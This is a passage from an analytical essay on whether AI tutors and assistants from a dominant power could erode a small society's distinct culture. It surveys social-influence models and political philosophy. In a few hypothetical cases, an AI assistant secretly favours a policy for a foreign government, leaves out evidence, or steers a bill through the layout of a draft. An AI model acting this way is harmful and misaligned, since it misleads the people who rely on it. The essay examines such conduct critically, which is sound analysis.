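Suppose tradition moves 2 percent of the way toward current practice each year. Tradition now stops moving only when it equals practice, and at that point it no longer pulls on practice. Only the AI's pull remains, so practice keeps moving until it reaches the AI's default. The difference disappears for any values of a and b, as long as the AI pulls at all.

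The difference can take centuries to fade. After one century, 61 percent of it is left with the numbers in the first row, 6 percent with those in the second, and 34 percent with those in the third. With the first row's numbers, 30 percent is still left after three centuries. Few people would plan that far ahead, so for practical purposes the first Halvia keeps its ways, while the second loses them within about a lifetime.

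Early mathematical models of social influence led to the same result. According to *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, Harary in 1959 and Abelson in 1964 proved that unanimity was inevitable in these models under certain conditions. So a difference can last only if part of the tradition stays fixed when practice changes, or if something stops the influence from reaching people.

### Axelrod's villages

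The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored the second possibility in a 1997 paper, which he reprinted in his book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. He asked why people don't all end up the same if they become more alike whenever they interact.

His computer model has 100 villages on a ten-by-ten grid. Each village has five cultural features, such as language or style of dress, and each feature can take ten forms, so five digits describe a culture. At every step the computer picks a village and one of its neighbours. The chance that they interact equals the share of features they have in common, and if they interact, the village copies one feature on which they differ. A village with culture 82330 and a neighbour with 67730 share the last two digits, so they have a 40 percent chance of interacting. If the village copies the neighbour's first digit, its culture becomes 62330 and the chance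 rises to 60 percent.

In Axelrod's simulations, every interaction makes two villages more alike, yet an average of 3.2 separate cultures survived. Copying stops once all neighbours are either identical or completely different, because villages with nothing in common never interact. With ten features instead of five, neighbours were more likely to share something, and every run ended in a single culture. With fifteen forms per feature instead of ten, neighbours were less likely to share anything, and an average of 20 cultures survived. When villages could interact with twelve others instead of four, the average number of surviving cultures fell from 3.4 to 1.5 across all the combinations of features and forms he tried.

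This does little to protect Halvia. The tutor speaks Halvian and helps with homework, so it has something in common with every child in the country, and anyone can talk to it wherever they live.

The protection is fragile even among the villages. An occasional random change can give two strangers their first shared feature, and then they start copying each other. Axelrod left such changes out because he couldn't make sense of the results. Later researchers found that, at low rates, these changes gradually reduce the surviving cultures to one. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) combines Axelrod's rule with influence from groups rather than single neighbours, which makes diversity much more robust. It concludes that differences may last because cultural groups can discourage experimentation.

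### Broadcasts that seemed to create diversity

Researchers soon added mass media to the simulated villages, as a message that anyone might copy from. In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (2005), González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci simulated 2,500 people who would have settled on one culture if left alone. When the message took up a small part of their attention, everyone adopted it. When it took up more than about 5 percent, many cultures survived, and the number grew as the message took up more of their attention.

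If that held for AI, Halvia could relax. Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, showed why it probably doesn't. In these models, as in Axelrod's, people ignore a message with which they have nothing in common. With five features that can each take five forms, the share of people in that position at the start is

(1 − 1/5)^5 = 0.33.

The broadcast can influence this third of the population only after their neighbours pass on a first feature that it shares. It then passes on the rest. A stronger broadcast leaves people less time to talk to their neighbours, so more of this group stays out of reach.

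The number of resulting cultures overstates how diverse the population is. In every run, the largest group consisted of people identical to the broadcast, and it outnumbered everyone else combined. On large grids, the other groups had about three members on average.

In *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift in a Model for Social Influence*, Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti changed the rule so that the message could affect anyone. With ten features, a person who shares none of them with the message still has a one in eleven chance of responding. They also let features change at random. A strong enough message made the population uniform in conditions where those random changes would otherwise have kept it mixed, but the population became mixed again when the message stopped.

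Mazzitello and colleagues compared this pattern with a Brazilian media campaign that promoted vasectomies. The monthly number of vasectomies at a large São Paulo clinic rose steeply during the campaign and declined afterwards, much as in the model. But they chose the model's time scale and other settings to suit the comparison, so the match is weak evidence.

*Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field* (Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez, 2008) gave the message something in common with everybody. The whole society adopted the message when confidence in it was above a certain level. Below that level, people became somewhat more alike in opposing it, an effect the paper calls negative publicity.

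A conversational AI fits these later assumptions better than the earlier ones. It can start from whatever the user already believes, so it can influence almost anyone. People who avoid it can still be influenced through neighbours who use it. Distrust is the main thing that could produce the opposite result.

In another version, two societies each receive media showing whatever is most common in the other. González-Avella, Cosenza and San Miguel (2012), in *A model for cross-cultural reciprocal interactions through mass media*, found that the two could merge, settle on separate cultures, or break into many small groups. A society could also mostly adopt the foreign culture while a large minority united around something else. Two separate, uniform cultures appeared only when exposure was very weak, as in one example where foreign media accounted for one interaction in a thousand. Halvians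 who consult a foreign assistant at school and at work are exposed to foreign influence far more often than that. The societies in the model also influence each other, whereas four million Halvians would have little effect on the dominant power.

### Fixed, retrained and personalised AI

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, July 2026) comes closest to the model with two pulls. It describes each author's style by how often she uses various words and constructions. In its model, each author has a fixed preferred style, and her actual style settles a fraction k of the way from it toward the AI's style.

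They compare an AI that stays the same, one that its developer keeps retraining on everybody's writing, and a personal AI for each author, which learns partly from her and partly from everyone. If ρ is the share of the personal AI's new material that comes from its own user, the difference between authors that survives is

(1 − k) / (1 − ρk).

This is the same formula as before if k equals a / (a + b) and ρ equals λ. With k at 0.8 and ρ at 0.75, half the difference survives, as in the third row of the table.

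If all authors conform equally, an AI that learns from everybody preserves no more variety than one that never changes. Retraining only changes where the authors converge, from the AI's original style to an average of their preferred styles, weighted by how much each contributes to the training. Even if everyone on Earth counted equally, Halvians would make up about 0.05 percent of that average. When authors conformed to different degrees, the retrained AI left less diversity than the fixed one in the main simulation. Full personalisation left three times as much diversity as no personalisation.

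Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much authors would choose to conform. An author gains from being easy to read, from keeping her own style and from standing out. If these benefits have weights of 1.5, 1 and 1, each author does best by moving a third of the way toward the AI. But an author who conforms also makes everyone else stand out less, which she has no reason to consider. All of them would be better off if nobody conformed, and diversity, measured by squared distance, would be 2.25 times as high. The Halvian parents who each picked the foreign-language school were in the same position. If people care little about standing out, however, convergence is useful standardization.

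The paper covers style but not ideas or values, and nobody has yet fitted its numbers to real writers. Its reassuring result about personalisation depends on the assumption that preferred styles never drift.

### AI that learns from people who learned from AI

Developers train new models on recent text and on users' preferences, both of which older models have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can lock a population into a false belief.

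In their mathematical model, people estimate some quantity from their own observations and also consult an AI, which forms its view from theirs. Each person takes the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it. She therefore counts her own opinion twice, the AI learns the result, and everyone's confidence grows. The group settles on a false answer when

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1,

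where trust of 1 means giving someone else's view as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, people's own observations win and everyone reaches the truth.

With four million Halvians, trust of just over 0.0005 on each side would be enough to cross the threshold. In practice it is probably harder to cross because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The theorem also concerns questions with a true answer that people can observe for themselves, which includes whether the tutor's algebra is right but not how much a granddaughter owes her grandmother.

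Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated people, all played by a small OpenAI model, discuss four opinions from a Reddit debating forum with an AI authority. The simulated people weren't told that the authority drew its views from theirs. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how copies of one language model behave when told to trust an authority, and real people may be harder to persuade.

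Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with OpenAI models over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morals, politics and religion in users' messages, which fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

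Something else may have changed around those three dates, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The messages also show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believe.

Lock-in would not necessarily make societies alike. If Halvia had a model that learned only from Halvians, the loop could fix Halvians in one view while keeping their opinion distinct from everyone else's. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that personal AI replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

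A related worry is knowledge collapse, which Peterson (quoted by Peter and colleagues) defines as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. Removing AI-written text from the training data wouldn't fully prevent it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, but the list came from the model. A Halvian journalist could do the same with wedding customs, and the next model would learn about Halvian weddings from her article.

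How far this goes depends on how people respond. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which AI replaces human effort and shared knowledge decays because nobody replenishes it. The collapse depends on how much less effort people make once they have AI, but this drop in effort was not measured. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people learn from an AI that tracks the population's average. They do better when they can override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. This safeguard works for farming methods or computer code, but it is weakest for values, because advice about matters such as family seldom fails so visibly.

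### How to measure a, b and λ

We can't tell from these models which row of the table applies to Halvia. The long school trial proposed earlier could estimate *a* if it also recorded how far each group's values started from the AI's and how much of that distance the group covered each year. The shift after a single conversation can't be multiplied by 365 to get a yearly figure, because later conversations may repeat the first or have less effect.

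Estimating b requires taking the AI away. If some schools stopped using the tutor for a year, researchers could measure how far pupils' values returned toward those of their parents. A follow-up after only a few weeks would mostly measure forgetting. To find out whether tradition itself is drifting, researchers would also have to question the grandparents, and do so again a decade later.

λ is the easiest to estimate, because it needs only an audit. Researchers divide the difference between the advice an AI gives in two countries by the difference in opinion between those countries. Jeripity Venkata's figures give 0.19 for Germany and Nigeria but 0.89 for Germany and India. The survey scores in that audit may come from the wrong questions, so neither number deserves much confidence, but such a wide range suggests that λ won't be the same for every country. Halvia, about which models know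 little, could easily be nearer the lower figure.

### What pulls a society back

Families probably contribute most to b, because they start before any tutor and can reward or punish a child for years. Schools reach every child for a fixed number of hours. Axelrod names universal schooling and the regulation of mass media as powerful ways for governments to spread a culture, but left both out of his model. Religion and local media repeat a society's expectations to adults as well.

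Some of these institutions can also keep tradition from drifting. A grandmother's memory changes with the times, but a scripture or a written record of how the elders settled each land dispute doesn't. People will reinterpret the text, perhaps with an AI's help, but they can still reread the original. A country that relies on living memory alone may have a strong b for one generation but no record of the original tradition to consult two generations later.

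Local media may protect cultural differences less dependably than they seem to. In González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues' version of Axelrod's model (*Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics*, 2007), weak local broadcasts that repeated whatever was most common nearby were better at producing one uniform culture than weak global broadcasts. The model has no national borders, so neighbouring regions could merge step by step. A Halvian broadcaster that stops at the border might make Halvians more like one another without making them more like foreigners.

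The institutions behind b can also start to carry the AI's influence. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that AI may increasingly mediate how people create culture, pass it on and choose among its variants. If the teacher plans her lessons with the foreign assistant and the priest drafts his sermons with it, the hours Halvians spend with them count toward b in the model but partly belong in a. A survey of how Halvians spend their time would not show this shift, because they would still spend as much time in class and at worship as their parents did.

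## Whether convergence without coercion wrongs a society

If the AI's pull proves stronger, Halvians sixty years from now might still hold their councils and keep their holidays. They would raise children, settle quarrels and look after the old much as people do in the dominant power. The world would have lost much of a distinct way of life, but it wouldn't follow that anyone had done wrong. A baker who loses his living because customers prefer a better baker has no complaint against her. A Halvian who thinks the dominant power has wronged her society needs to explain why her case is different.

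### The complaint in four steps

Her argument might run as follows:

1. A society has a weighty interest in deciding its own way of life.
2. Influence from abroad can damage this interest even if nobody uses force.
3. The dominant power is answerable for the damage.
4. So the dominant power should hold back.

The interest at stake is in deciding how to live. An interest in keeping a way of life would be damaged by every reform, including the ones Halvians want. A society that argues about its land law for two years and then copies a foreign one has decided for itself as fully as a society that sticks with its elders. Convergence alone therefore can't wrong a society. The complaint has to be that the tutor, the office assistant or the job market changed Halvia by bypassing the Halvians' own decisions.

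It is also unclear whose interest this is. The councils may want young people to stay, while the girl with the scholarship may want to leave. If "society" can complain about whatever tempts her abroad, the complaint in practice belongs to the people who speak for society, who may not include her. Most philosophers who defend the interest avoid this problem by basing it on what culture does for each member.

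### Why a culture might matter to the people in it

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave the best-known argument of this sort in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that freedom means choosing among options and being able to change one's mind. The options have to mean something to the chooser, and people learn those meanings from the language and history they grow up with. A "societal culture" supplies such options across all of life, including school, work, worship and politics. So anyone who cares about freedom should care whether people have a secure societal culture, and for most people it should be their own, because changing cultures is slow and difficult. Kymlicka compares giving up one's culture to taking a vow of poverty, which some people do gladly, though it is still reasonable for everyone else to want an income.

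This helps Halvia less than it seems to. Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at any given time. In the 1960s, French-speaking Quebeckers removed their schools and hospitals from the Catholic Church's control and became one of the more secular populations in North America. On his account, they changed their culture without losing it, because they kept a full set of institutions in their own language. Halvians who stop taking land quarrels to the elders have done something similar. They would have a complaint only if Halvian-speaking schools, courts and employers dwindled until nobody could live a full life in the language. A tutor that speaks good Halvian might delay that. Kymlicka could therefore regard Halvian culture as safe even when little besides its language still set it apart.

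In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz link people's dignity to the groups they belong to. People belong to certain groups without having to earn it, and this gives them a secure sense of identity. When a group's culture decays, its members have fewer and less attractive options, and when outsiders despise the group, its members find it harder to respect themselves. An AI tutor that treated duty to grandparents as a quaint obstacle could do some harm of this kind. But Margalit and Raz were arguing that such groups have a claim to govern themselves, and Halvia already does.

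The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts that people need cultural materials but denies that these must all come from one culture. *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) describes a San Franciscan of Irish descent who learns Spanish, practices Buddhist meditation and uses Japanese equipment to listen to a Maori soprano singing Verdi. This man seems to have plenty of meaningful options. Waldron also thinks that protecting a culture can ruin it, because cultures stay alive by changing in response to others, and one that the authorities keep unchanged becomes something like a theme park.

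Kymlicka has a good reply, which is that the San Franciscan hasn't left his societal culture. He went to school in English and votes and signs contracts in it, and the Chinese restaurants he enjoys are part of that culture. A Halvian who had to study, vote and sign contracts in a foreign language would be in a very different position. The San Franciscan also depends on people who live less eclectically than he does. He can meditate like a Buddhist because communities elsewhere have kept the practice alive for more than two thousand years. If everyone drew on the same few sources, there would be fewer practices to borrow.

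Kwame Anthony Appiah, a British-Ghanaian philosopher, distrusts the wish to preserve cultures. In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), he defends cultural "contamination", a term that critics in ancient Rome used against the playwright Terence for mixing several Greek plays into one Latin comedy. Appiah worries that preservation could trap people in differences they would like to escape. If villagers give up their traditional cloth because they can no longer afford it, he sees their poverty as a serious problem. If they can afford the cloth but prefer T-shirts, he thinks outsiders have no business being disappointed in them.

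People have an interest in a good range of options that they understand, and in not being looked down on. Waldron and Appiah seem right that nobody has an interest in being different from foreigners as such. The world Cowen expects from trade, in which every country has the same wide variety, would therefore serve people well, while one in which every country adopted the dominant power's opinions would serve them badly. People also have an interest in shared options that a Halvian can't keep up alone, such as having elders settle land quarrels. Foreign influence can therefore damage something that matters to Halvians, though it is narrower than "the Halvian way of life".

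### Variety as a search for better ways to live

Other writers defend cultural variety because it benefits humanity as a whole. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that present values probably contain serious mistakes, as those of slave-owning societies did. If one set of values permanently took over the world, its mistakes would never be corrected. He favors a "morally exploratory" world in which societies try different arrangements and better ones gradually win out. He suggests that the world may already be too uniform, noting that during the pandemic in 2020 no country let researchers test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, although this could have shown sooner which ones worked.

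The logic is that of any search. If each of *n* independent societies has a probability *p* of discovering some valuable institution within a century, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 190 societies think independently and each has a 2 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 98 percent. If the same countries move together in ten blocs, the chance drops to 18 percent, and for a single world culture it is 2 percent. The last two figures are too low, because cities and religious communities within a large society can run their own experiments. But the drop is steep enough that having fewer independent societies would still make finding it less likely.

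Robin Hanson, an American economist, makes a more pessimistic version of the argument in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). He thinks cultures evolve well when there are many of them, when they change slowly, and when those with harmful values shrink or disappear. The modern world has fewer and larger cultures, which change fast and rarely suffer for their errors, so their values can drift in any direction. His main example is birth rates too low to replace the population.

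Hanson judges a culture by whether it survives and grows, but bad practices can last too, as slavery did for thousands of years. His picture of a world merging into one culture fits birth rates much better than values, which have moved apart. The scenario's minimal order also forbids conquest, which used to be one of the main ways cultures died out, so even a very diverse peaceful world might lack the selection he wants.

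The argument from variety gives everyone a reason to be sorry if Halvia becomes like everywhere else, but it doesn't give Halvia a complaint against anyone. If the loss falls on humanity, Halvians are among those who cause it, and it would be strange to tell the girl that she wrongs the human race by taking the scholarship. People aren't obliged to keep living a certain way so that others can learn from the result. The argument also has some internal tension, because the purpose of finding a better institution is for other societies to copy it, which makes them converge. A defender of variety should welcome that convergence and worry about the kind in which societies copy something before anyone has compared it with the alternatives, as with the tribunal in the Halvian land bill.

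### How much Rawls's toleration rules out

If Halvians have an interest worth protecting, the complaint must next show that influence without force can damage it in a way that others ought to avoid. Rawls offers surprisingly strong support for this claim. He thinks it unreasonable for a liberal people to pay other peoples, as part of its foreign policy, to become more liberal. He thinks an organization such as an ideal United Nations shouldn't offer its members such incentives either, because that would set them against one another. A decent society that wants to reform may ask for a loan from something like the International Monetary Fund, but the lender should treat the request like any other. Self-determination is an important good for a people, he writes, and a liberal foreign policy should not even "take on the appearance of being coercive". In an earlier chapter he agrees with the French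 thinker Raymond Aron that lasting peace requires states not to try to spread their institutions.

A subsidy isn't coercive, because Halvia can turn the money down and be no worse off than before. So Rawls must think toleration rules out more than force. Yet elsewhere he writes as if force were the only issue. He warns against "coercively insisting that all societies be liberal", and concludes that decency is enough to override the reasons for sanctions or forcible intervention, without considering milder measures.

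Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, prefers the demanding reading because Rawls sets it out explicitly and at length, and accepts an awkward consequence of it when he rejects incentives. Rawls's remarks about force come in passing, mostly when he is answering other people's views. Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, reads him just as strictly. Williams thinks Rawls gave toleration too much weight to leave room for even "soft" promotion of democracy, although his own ideal of justice was strongly egalitarian. Just as liberals don't try to correct a reasonable neighbour's religion, a liberal people shouldn't try to correct a decent people's constitution, even if that people isn't moving towards democracy and may never reach it.

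This interpretation is convincing, but it makes Rawls's position harder to defend, as Katzer shows. Self-determination usually means freedom from outside coercion. In international law it supports claims to statehood or political autonomy, but not a claim against being offered incentives. Many people would agree that other states shouldn't force a decent society to change, but far fewer would object to those states putting mild pressure on it or giving it the impression that it ought to change. A society under mild pressure can still carry on as before, so its self-determination seems intact. Katzer concludes that Rawls's balance between a people's attachment to its own institutions and a liberal people's commitment to justice is reasonable, but so is the opposite balance.

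Katzer's argument about mild pressure works best when the society notices the pressure. If a foreign government offers the councils money for a new constitution, the councils know about the offer, can debate it and can decide to refuse. Nobody offers Halvia's families anything in return for a different view of grandmothers, so the families never reach a point where they accept or refuse the change. This kind of influence is softer than a subsidy but harder to decide about. The demanding reading of Rawls would be easier to defend if it rested on this difference, but Rawls was thinking of governments that make open offers, and he worried that those offers were insulting.

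Rawls didn't object to convergence itself. He believed that liberal democracy is superior, and hoped that a decent society, if treated with respect, would come to see this and reform on its own. He also gave liberal citizens every right to criticize decent societies in public, but he wanted to rule out a government policy of making other peoples liberal.

### When the money is private

Rawls allowed an exception to his rule against subsidies: "persons in civil society may raise private funds for that purpose." He didn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that a government acts in the name of its whole people. When it pays Halvia to reform, it officially judges Halvia inferior, whereas a foundation that does the same expresses only its donors' opinion. Scale may also have mattered. The phrase suggests charities and churches collecting small donations, which no decent society needs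 to fear.

A company that supplies the tutor to every child in Halvia is also private. Read literally, Rawls's rule gives even less reason to object to the company than to the charity, because the company wants customers and doesn't care whether Halvia becomes liberal. If that reading is right, the rule doesn't cover the largest channel of influence in the scenario, and a dominant power could follow the rule fully while its companies remade the countries around it.

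The exception also gets harder to apply when a state helps its companies abroad, as the United States does with its AI export packages, partly to spread American "governance models". If Halvia's tax office bought such a package with American credit, the seller would be private but part of the money would be public. Rawls's objection would apply only to the extent that Washington was paying to spread its models of governance rather than to help its exporters, and real programmes usually do both.

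Rawls's distinction between public and private funds therefore seems to reflect a real concern, the insult in an official verdict, but it doesn't explain why a Halvian who isn't insulted might still mind the tutor. She worries that one supplier affects how a whole generation thinks and that nobody in Halvia has any say in it.

### Fair terms can have unequal effects

Defenders of the dominant power can also find their best argument in Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), his account of justice within a single country, he distinguishes two kinds of state neutrality between ways of life. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't set out to favour one of them, and neutral in effect if its policies don't change how likely each is to win and keep followers. Rawls asks for a kind of neutrality of aim but gives up on neutrality of effect as impracticable. When people are free to leave their religion,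 strict sects lose members, and this does the sects no injustice. He took from Isaiah Berlin the idea that no social world has room for every good way of life.

The same seems to hold between countries. If the minimal order lets the foreign tutor in, the elders lose influence, and if it keeps the tutor out, girls who would have liked a second opinion don't get one. Every order affects cultures, so a society can't have a right to one that doesn't. In *The Law of Peoples* Rawls also refuses to let a religion defend its intolerance, or its subjection of women, on the ground that it couldn't survive otherwise. A defender of the tutor could say that if some Halvian customs last only as long as nobody hears of an alternative, their decline isn't the tutor's fault.

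This answers anyone who complains about convergence as such. It is less successful against the complaint about deciding, for two reasons. The first is that Rawls excused unequal effects within a society that has fair background institutions. Its citizens share a legislature and courts, and the state limits inequalities of wealth so that the rich can't control political life. Without such arrangements, he thought, constitutional liberties are "purely formal". Halvians share no legislature with the dominant power, and the minimal order does nothing to limit the wealth of its companies. Rawls would not have extended the domestic arrangements to the world, since he thought well-ordered peoples owe help only to societies that lack the means for decent institutions. But without those arrangements, his excuse for unequal effects doesn't automatically extend to the world either.

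The other reason is that the aims behind a language model are hard to identify. The company looks neutral in aim because nobody there set out to loosen Halvian family ties. But somebody may have written a document of principles that stresses personal autonomy, and somebody chose the raters. These people wanted the model to give good advice as they understood it, and missionaries had aims of that kind too.

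Some liberals defend a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which compares how much a policy helps or hinders each way of life instead of looking only at motives or results. A library that buys books in every local language in proportion to its readers is neutral in this sense, even if everyone borrows the English ones. By this standard, an AI company would owe Halvians a tutor that handles their customs as competently as those of the company's home market, but it wouldn't have to guarantee that the customs survive. The audits suggest that companies don't meet this standard yet.

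### Reasoned and alien control

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, calls for a world in which no other state, international agency or multinational corporation dominates a people. He judges an influence by its effect on the people who receive it, so his test also covers private money, which Rawls left out.

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which takes slavery as its model of unfreedom. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day and still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any moment. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit builds this into an account of control between states:

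1. One party has control over another's choice if it wants a certain outcome and makes that outcome more likely.
2. The control is reasoned if it works through arguments the other can reject or offers the other can refuse. All the other's options are still there afterwards.
3. The control is alien if it removes an option, replaces it with a worse one by attaching a penalty, misrepresents it, or impairs the other's ability to reason about it.
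4. Alien control doesn't require any action. If a powerful party is watching and would step in should the choice go the wrong way, the weaker party chooses only by its leave.

Suppose the dominant power wants Halvia to adopt individual land titles. If it publishes studies in favour of them or offers to pay for a land registry, it exercises reasoned control. If it forges a study or arranges for the office assistant to leave out the evidence for elders, the control is alien. On the demanding reading, Rawls would object to a subsidy meant to make Halvia more liberal, but Pettit need not, as long as Halvia can refuse it without fear. Pettit does have grounds to object to many things that involve neither force nor public money. For example, a campaign that used the persuasive but less accurate methods in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would move from reasoned to alien control as it made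 more false claims.

At the fourth step, the company behind the tutor could change its advice on family, land or religion tonight, in every Halvian home, without asking anyone. Even if it never does so for a sinister purpose, on a republican view Halvians are in a position that free people should not be in. How bad that position is depends on how easily they could detect a change, object to it and switch suppliers.

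Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, explains how a people can be dominated as a group. Domination removes individuals' choices, makes them anxious to please whoever has power over them, and takes away their standing as people whose word counts. All three harms have collective versions. For example, a state that wants to offer free health care may quietly drop the plan because it guesses that more powerful parties would disapprove, even if each of its citizens is completely free in private life.

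Her account rests on a puzzle about group decisions that Christian List and Pettit have studied. Suppose three Halvian councils must decide whether a tribunal should replace the elders. They agree that it should do so only if the elders have become too slow and a tribunal would be fair.

| Council | Are the elders too slow? | Would a tribunal be fair? | Should it replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
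| Farmers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traders | Yes | No | No |
| Clergy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for the change but rejects the change itself. To act consistently, Halvia can't just add up its members' opinions. It has to reason as a group, for instance by voting on the two reasons and accepting what follows, or by voting on the change and then revisiting the reasons. For Gädeke, collective domination consists in power over this practice of reasoning together.

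Because of this puzzle, the assistant can decide the outcome of the civil servant's bill through the layout of its draft, without changing any Halvian's opinion. The tribunal wins if the draft puts the two reasons to the councils separately, and the elders win if it puts the whole bill to them. None of the experiments on persuasion would detect this, since they measure individuals' opinions.

Gädeke also thinks Pettit protects too few states. In his international order, only states that represent their people have a claim against domination, and he worries that protecting oppressive ones would license mayhem. She replies that a people under a bad government still has the power to found new institutions, and that outsiders who dominate its state dominate this power too. Nor can outsiders easily justify their domination by the individuals they have helped, because domination is a standing relationship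 and a good deed within it doesn't end it. Halvia would probably qualify for protection under Pettit's rules, but Gädeke's reply matters if someone defends the company's hold over Halvia by saying that its tutor frees girls from strict families. Even if it does and the girls are grateful, the company still holds a power over Halvia that nobody there can check.

### Harm that nobody intends

Mark Rigstad raises a more serious problem for Pettit, who treats domination as something that identifiable agents impose, either on purpose or through negligence. Rigstad thinks this leaves out structural domination, in which the world economy or the state system keeps people down even though no one in particular is doing it. He also argues that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are from one another and how far a state can secure its citizens' freedom on its own.

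Much of what happens to Halvia fits Rigstad's description. Nobody planned the tribunal in the draft bill, and the parents who take their children out of Halvian-speaking schools mean no harm to the language. If the complaint requires someone to be at fault, it fails in these cases, however large the loss.

Pettit's own category of negligence covers more of these cases than one might think. Researchers have published audits of models' values for years, and any company that sells a tutor to children in a hundred countries can read them. Suppose the company knows that its tutor steers Halvian children away from what their families believe, and could correct this cheaply but doesn't. It is then negligent, even though it doesn't intend to change Halvia. The case for negligence is weaker if a correction would be expensive or if nobody has measured the tutor's bias, and perhaps nobody has done so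 in a language with only four million speakers.

Even where there is no negligence, the dominant power may have a duty to act. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the American philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that people who take part in an unjust structure share a duty to change it even if none of them is to blame, and that those who have more power or benefit more should do more. On this view, much of the duty falls on the dominant power. Halvian employers and parents share it because they take part in the structure too, so Halvians would be asking the dominant power to help them change the structure rather than to stop wronging them.

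It seems best to separate a society's complaint of domination from a claim to assistance. If every unwelcome social pattern counts as domination, the word no longer distinguishes control by an agent from changes that nobody controls. Gädeke wants to widen Pettit's theory in other ways but keeps its focus on agents. A society has a full complaint when someone controlled its choices and knew it, or should have known. In other cases, it may have a claim to assistance.

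### Four cases

None of these philosophers wrote about AI tutors, so the verdicts in the table are extrapolations. Each case leaves out force and threats.

| Case | Rawls, if toleration only forbids force | Rawls, on the demanding reading | Pettit | If domination can be structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular foreign series | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong | Probably no wrong |
| A cheap foreign AI tutor | No wrong | Wrong if a state funds it to make Halvia more liberal | Wrong if Halvians can't check it, contest it or leave | Possibly a wrong |
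| A state-tuned assistant that hides its aim | No wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A language abandoned for wages | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong | Possibly a wrong |

Suppose Halvians love a foreign drama in which daughters leave home at eighteen and prosper. It may change them, as cable television seems to have changed Indian villagers. But viewers know they are watching a story, can see where it is set and can turn it off. The drama adds an option, or at least the idea of one. Such programmes may have harmed Fijian schoolgirls. If so, the girls have a complaint about their health, but that does not give Fiji a complaint about its self-determination.

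The cheap tutor is the hardest case. Parents chose it, the company hides nothing, and the children learn a lot. It doesn't impair their reasoning and may well improve it. But a child who has talked to it since she was six also gets from it some of the standards by which she will later judge it. If she approves of its influence at forty, her approval can't settle whether that influence was legitimate. Her grandmother's disapproval can't settle it either, because the grandmother's standards were also shaped by others.

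Every school shapes children before they can consent, so the tutor isn't wrong merely because it does too. But Halvian parents who dislike what the village school teaches can complain to the councils. In a decent society, officials owe dissenters a reasoned reply, while nobody at the company owes them one. On this account, Halvians can reasonably object that the tutor conveys its view of how children should live to almost every child in the country and that no Halvian institution can question that view, though they can't reasonably demand that the tutor agree with them.

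In the hidden case, suppose the dominant power's government wants foreigners to be able to buy Halvian land, and secretly pays the assistant's maker to favour individual titles. This is clearly alien control, because the assistant misrepresents the options to the people who rely on it. Rawls, on the demanding reading, also objects. He thought that peoples who tolerate one another owe one another public reasons for what they do, and a government can't give public reasons for a policy it conceals. The scheme is permissible only if force is all that toleration forbids, and that is a good reason to reject this reading as an account of what societies owe one another, whatever Rawls meant.

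The hidden case also shows that an attempt to influence people can wrong them even if it fails. A government that tried hidden persuasion like that in Velez and colleagues' experiment might waste its money, but Halvians could still justly resent the attempt. The tutor could change them much more and give them less reason for resentment. How much a channel changes a society is therefore a poor guide to how badly anyone has behaved.

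When families give up Halvian for the sake of wages, no one controls their choices, so nothing is wrong by Pettit's test. It is more revealing to ask, as Appiah does about the cloth, whether they would still switch if Halvian speakers earned just as much. If they would, outsiders should leave them alone. If they wouldn't, Halvians may be losing something that most of them would have given something up to keep. Their own councils should act first, and can subsidize Halvian schools or make Halvian the language of public offices. The dominant power's main duty is to let the councils do so.

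The answer changes if force contributed to the convergence earlier. A state whose ban on Halvian in schools pushed the language past its tipping point can't describe the later decline as free choice. It owes Halvia repair for the continuing decline, even if everyone who enforced the ban is dead.

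## Whether and how a minimal order should limit cross-border persuasion

The dominant power should at least let a society like Halvia protect itself. It is less clear whether the minimal order should also restrict persuasion across borders. Governments have tried to write such rules since the early days of radio, and the results mostly disappointed the rules' supporters.

### Radio, satellites and the right to listen

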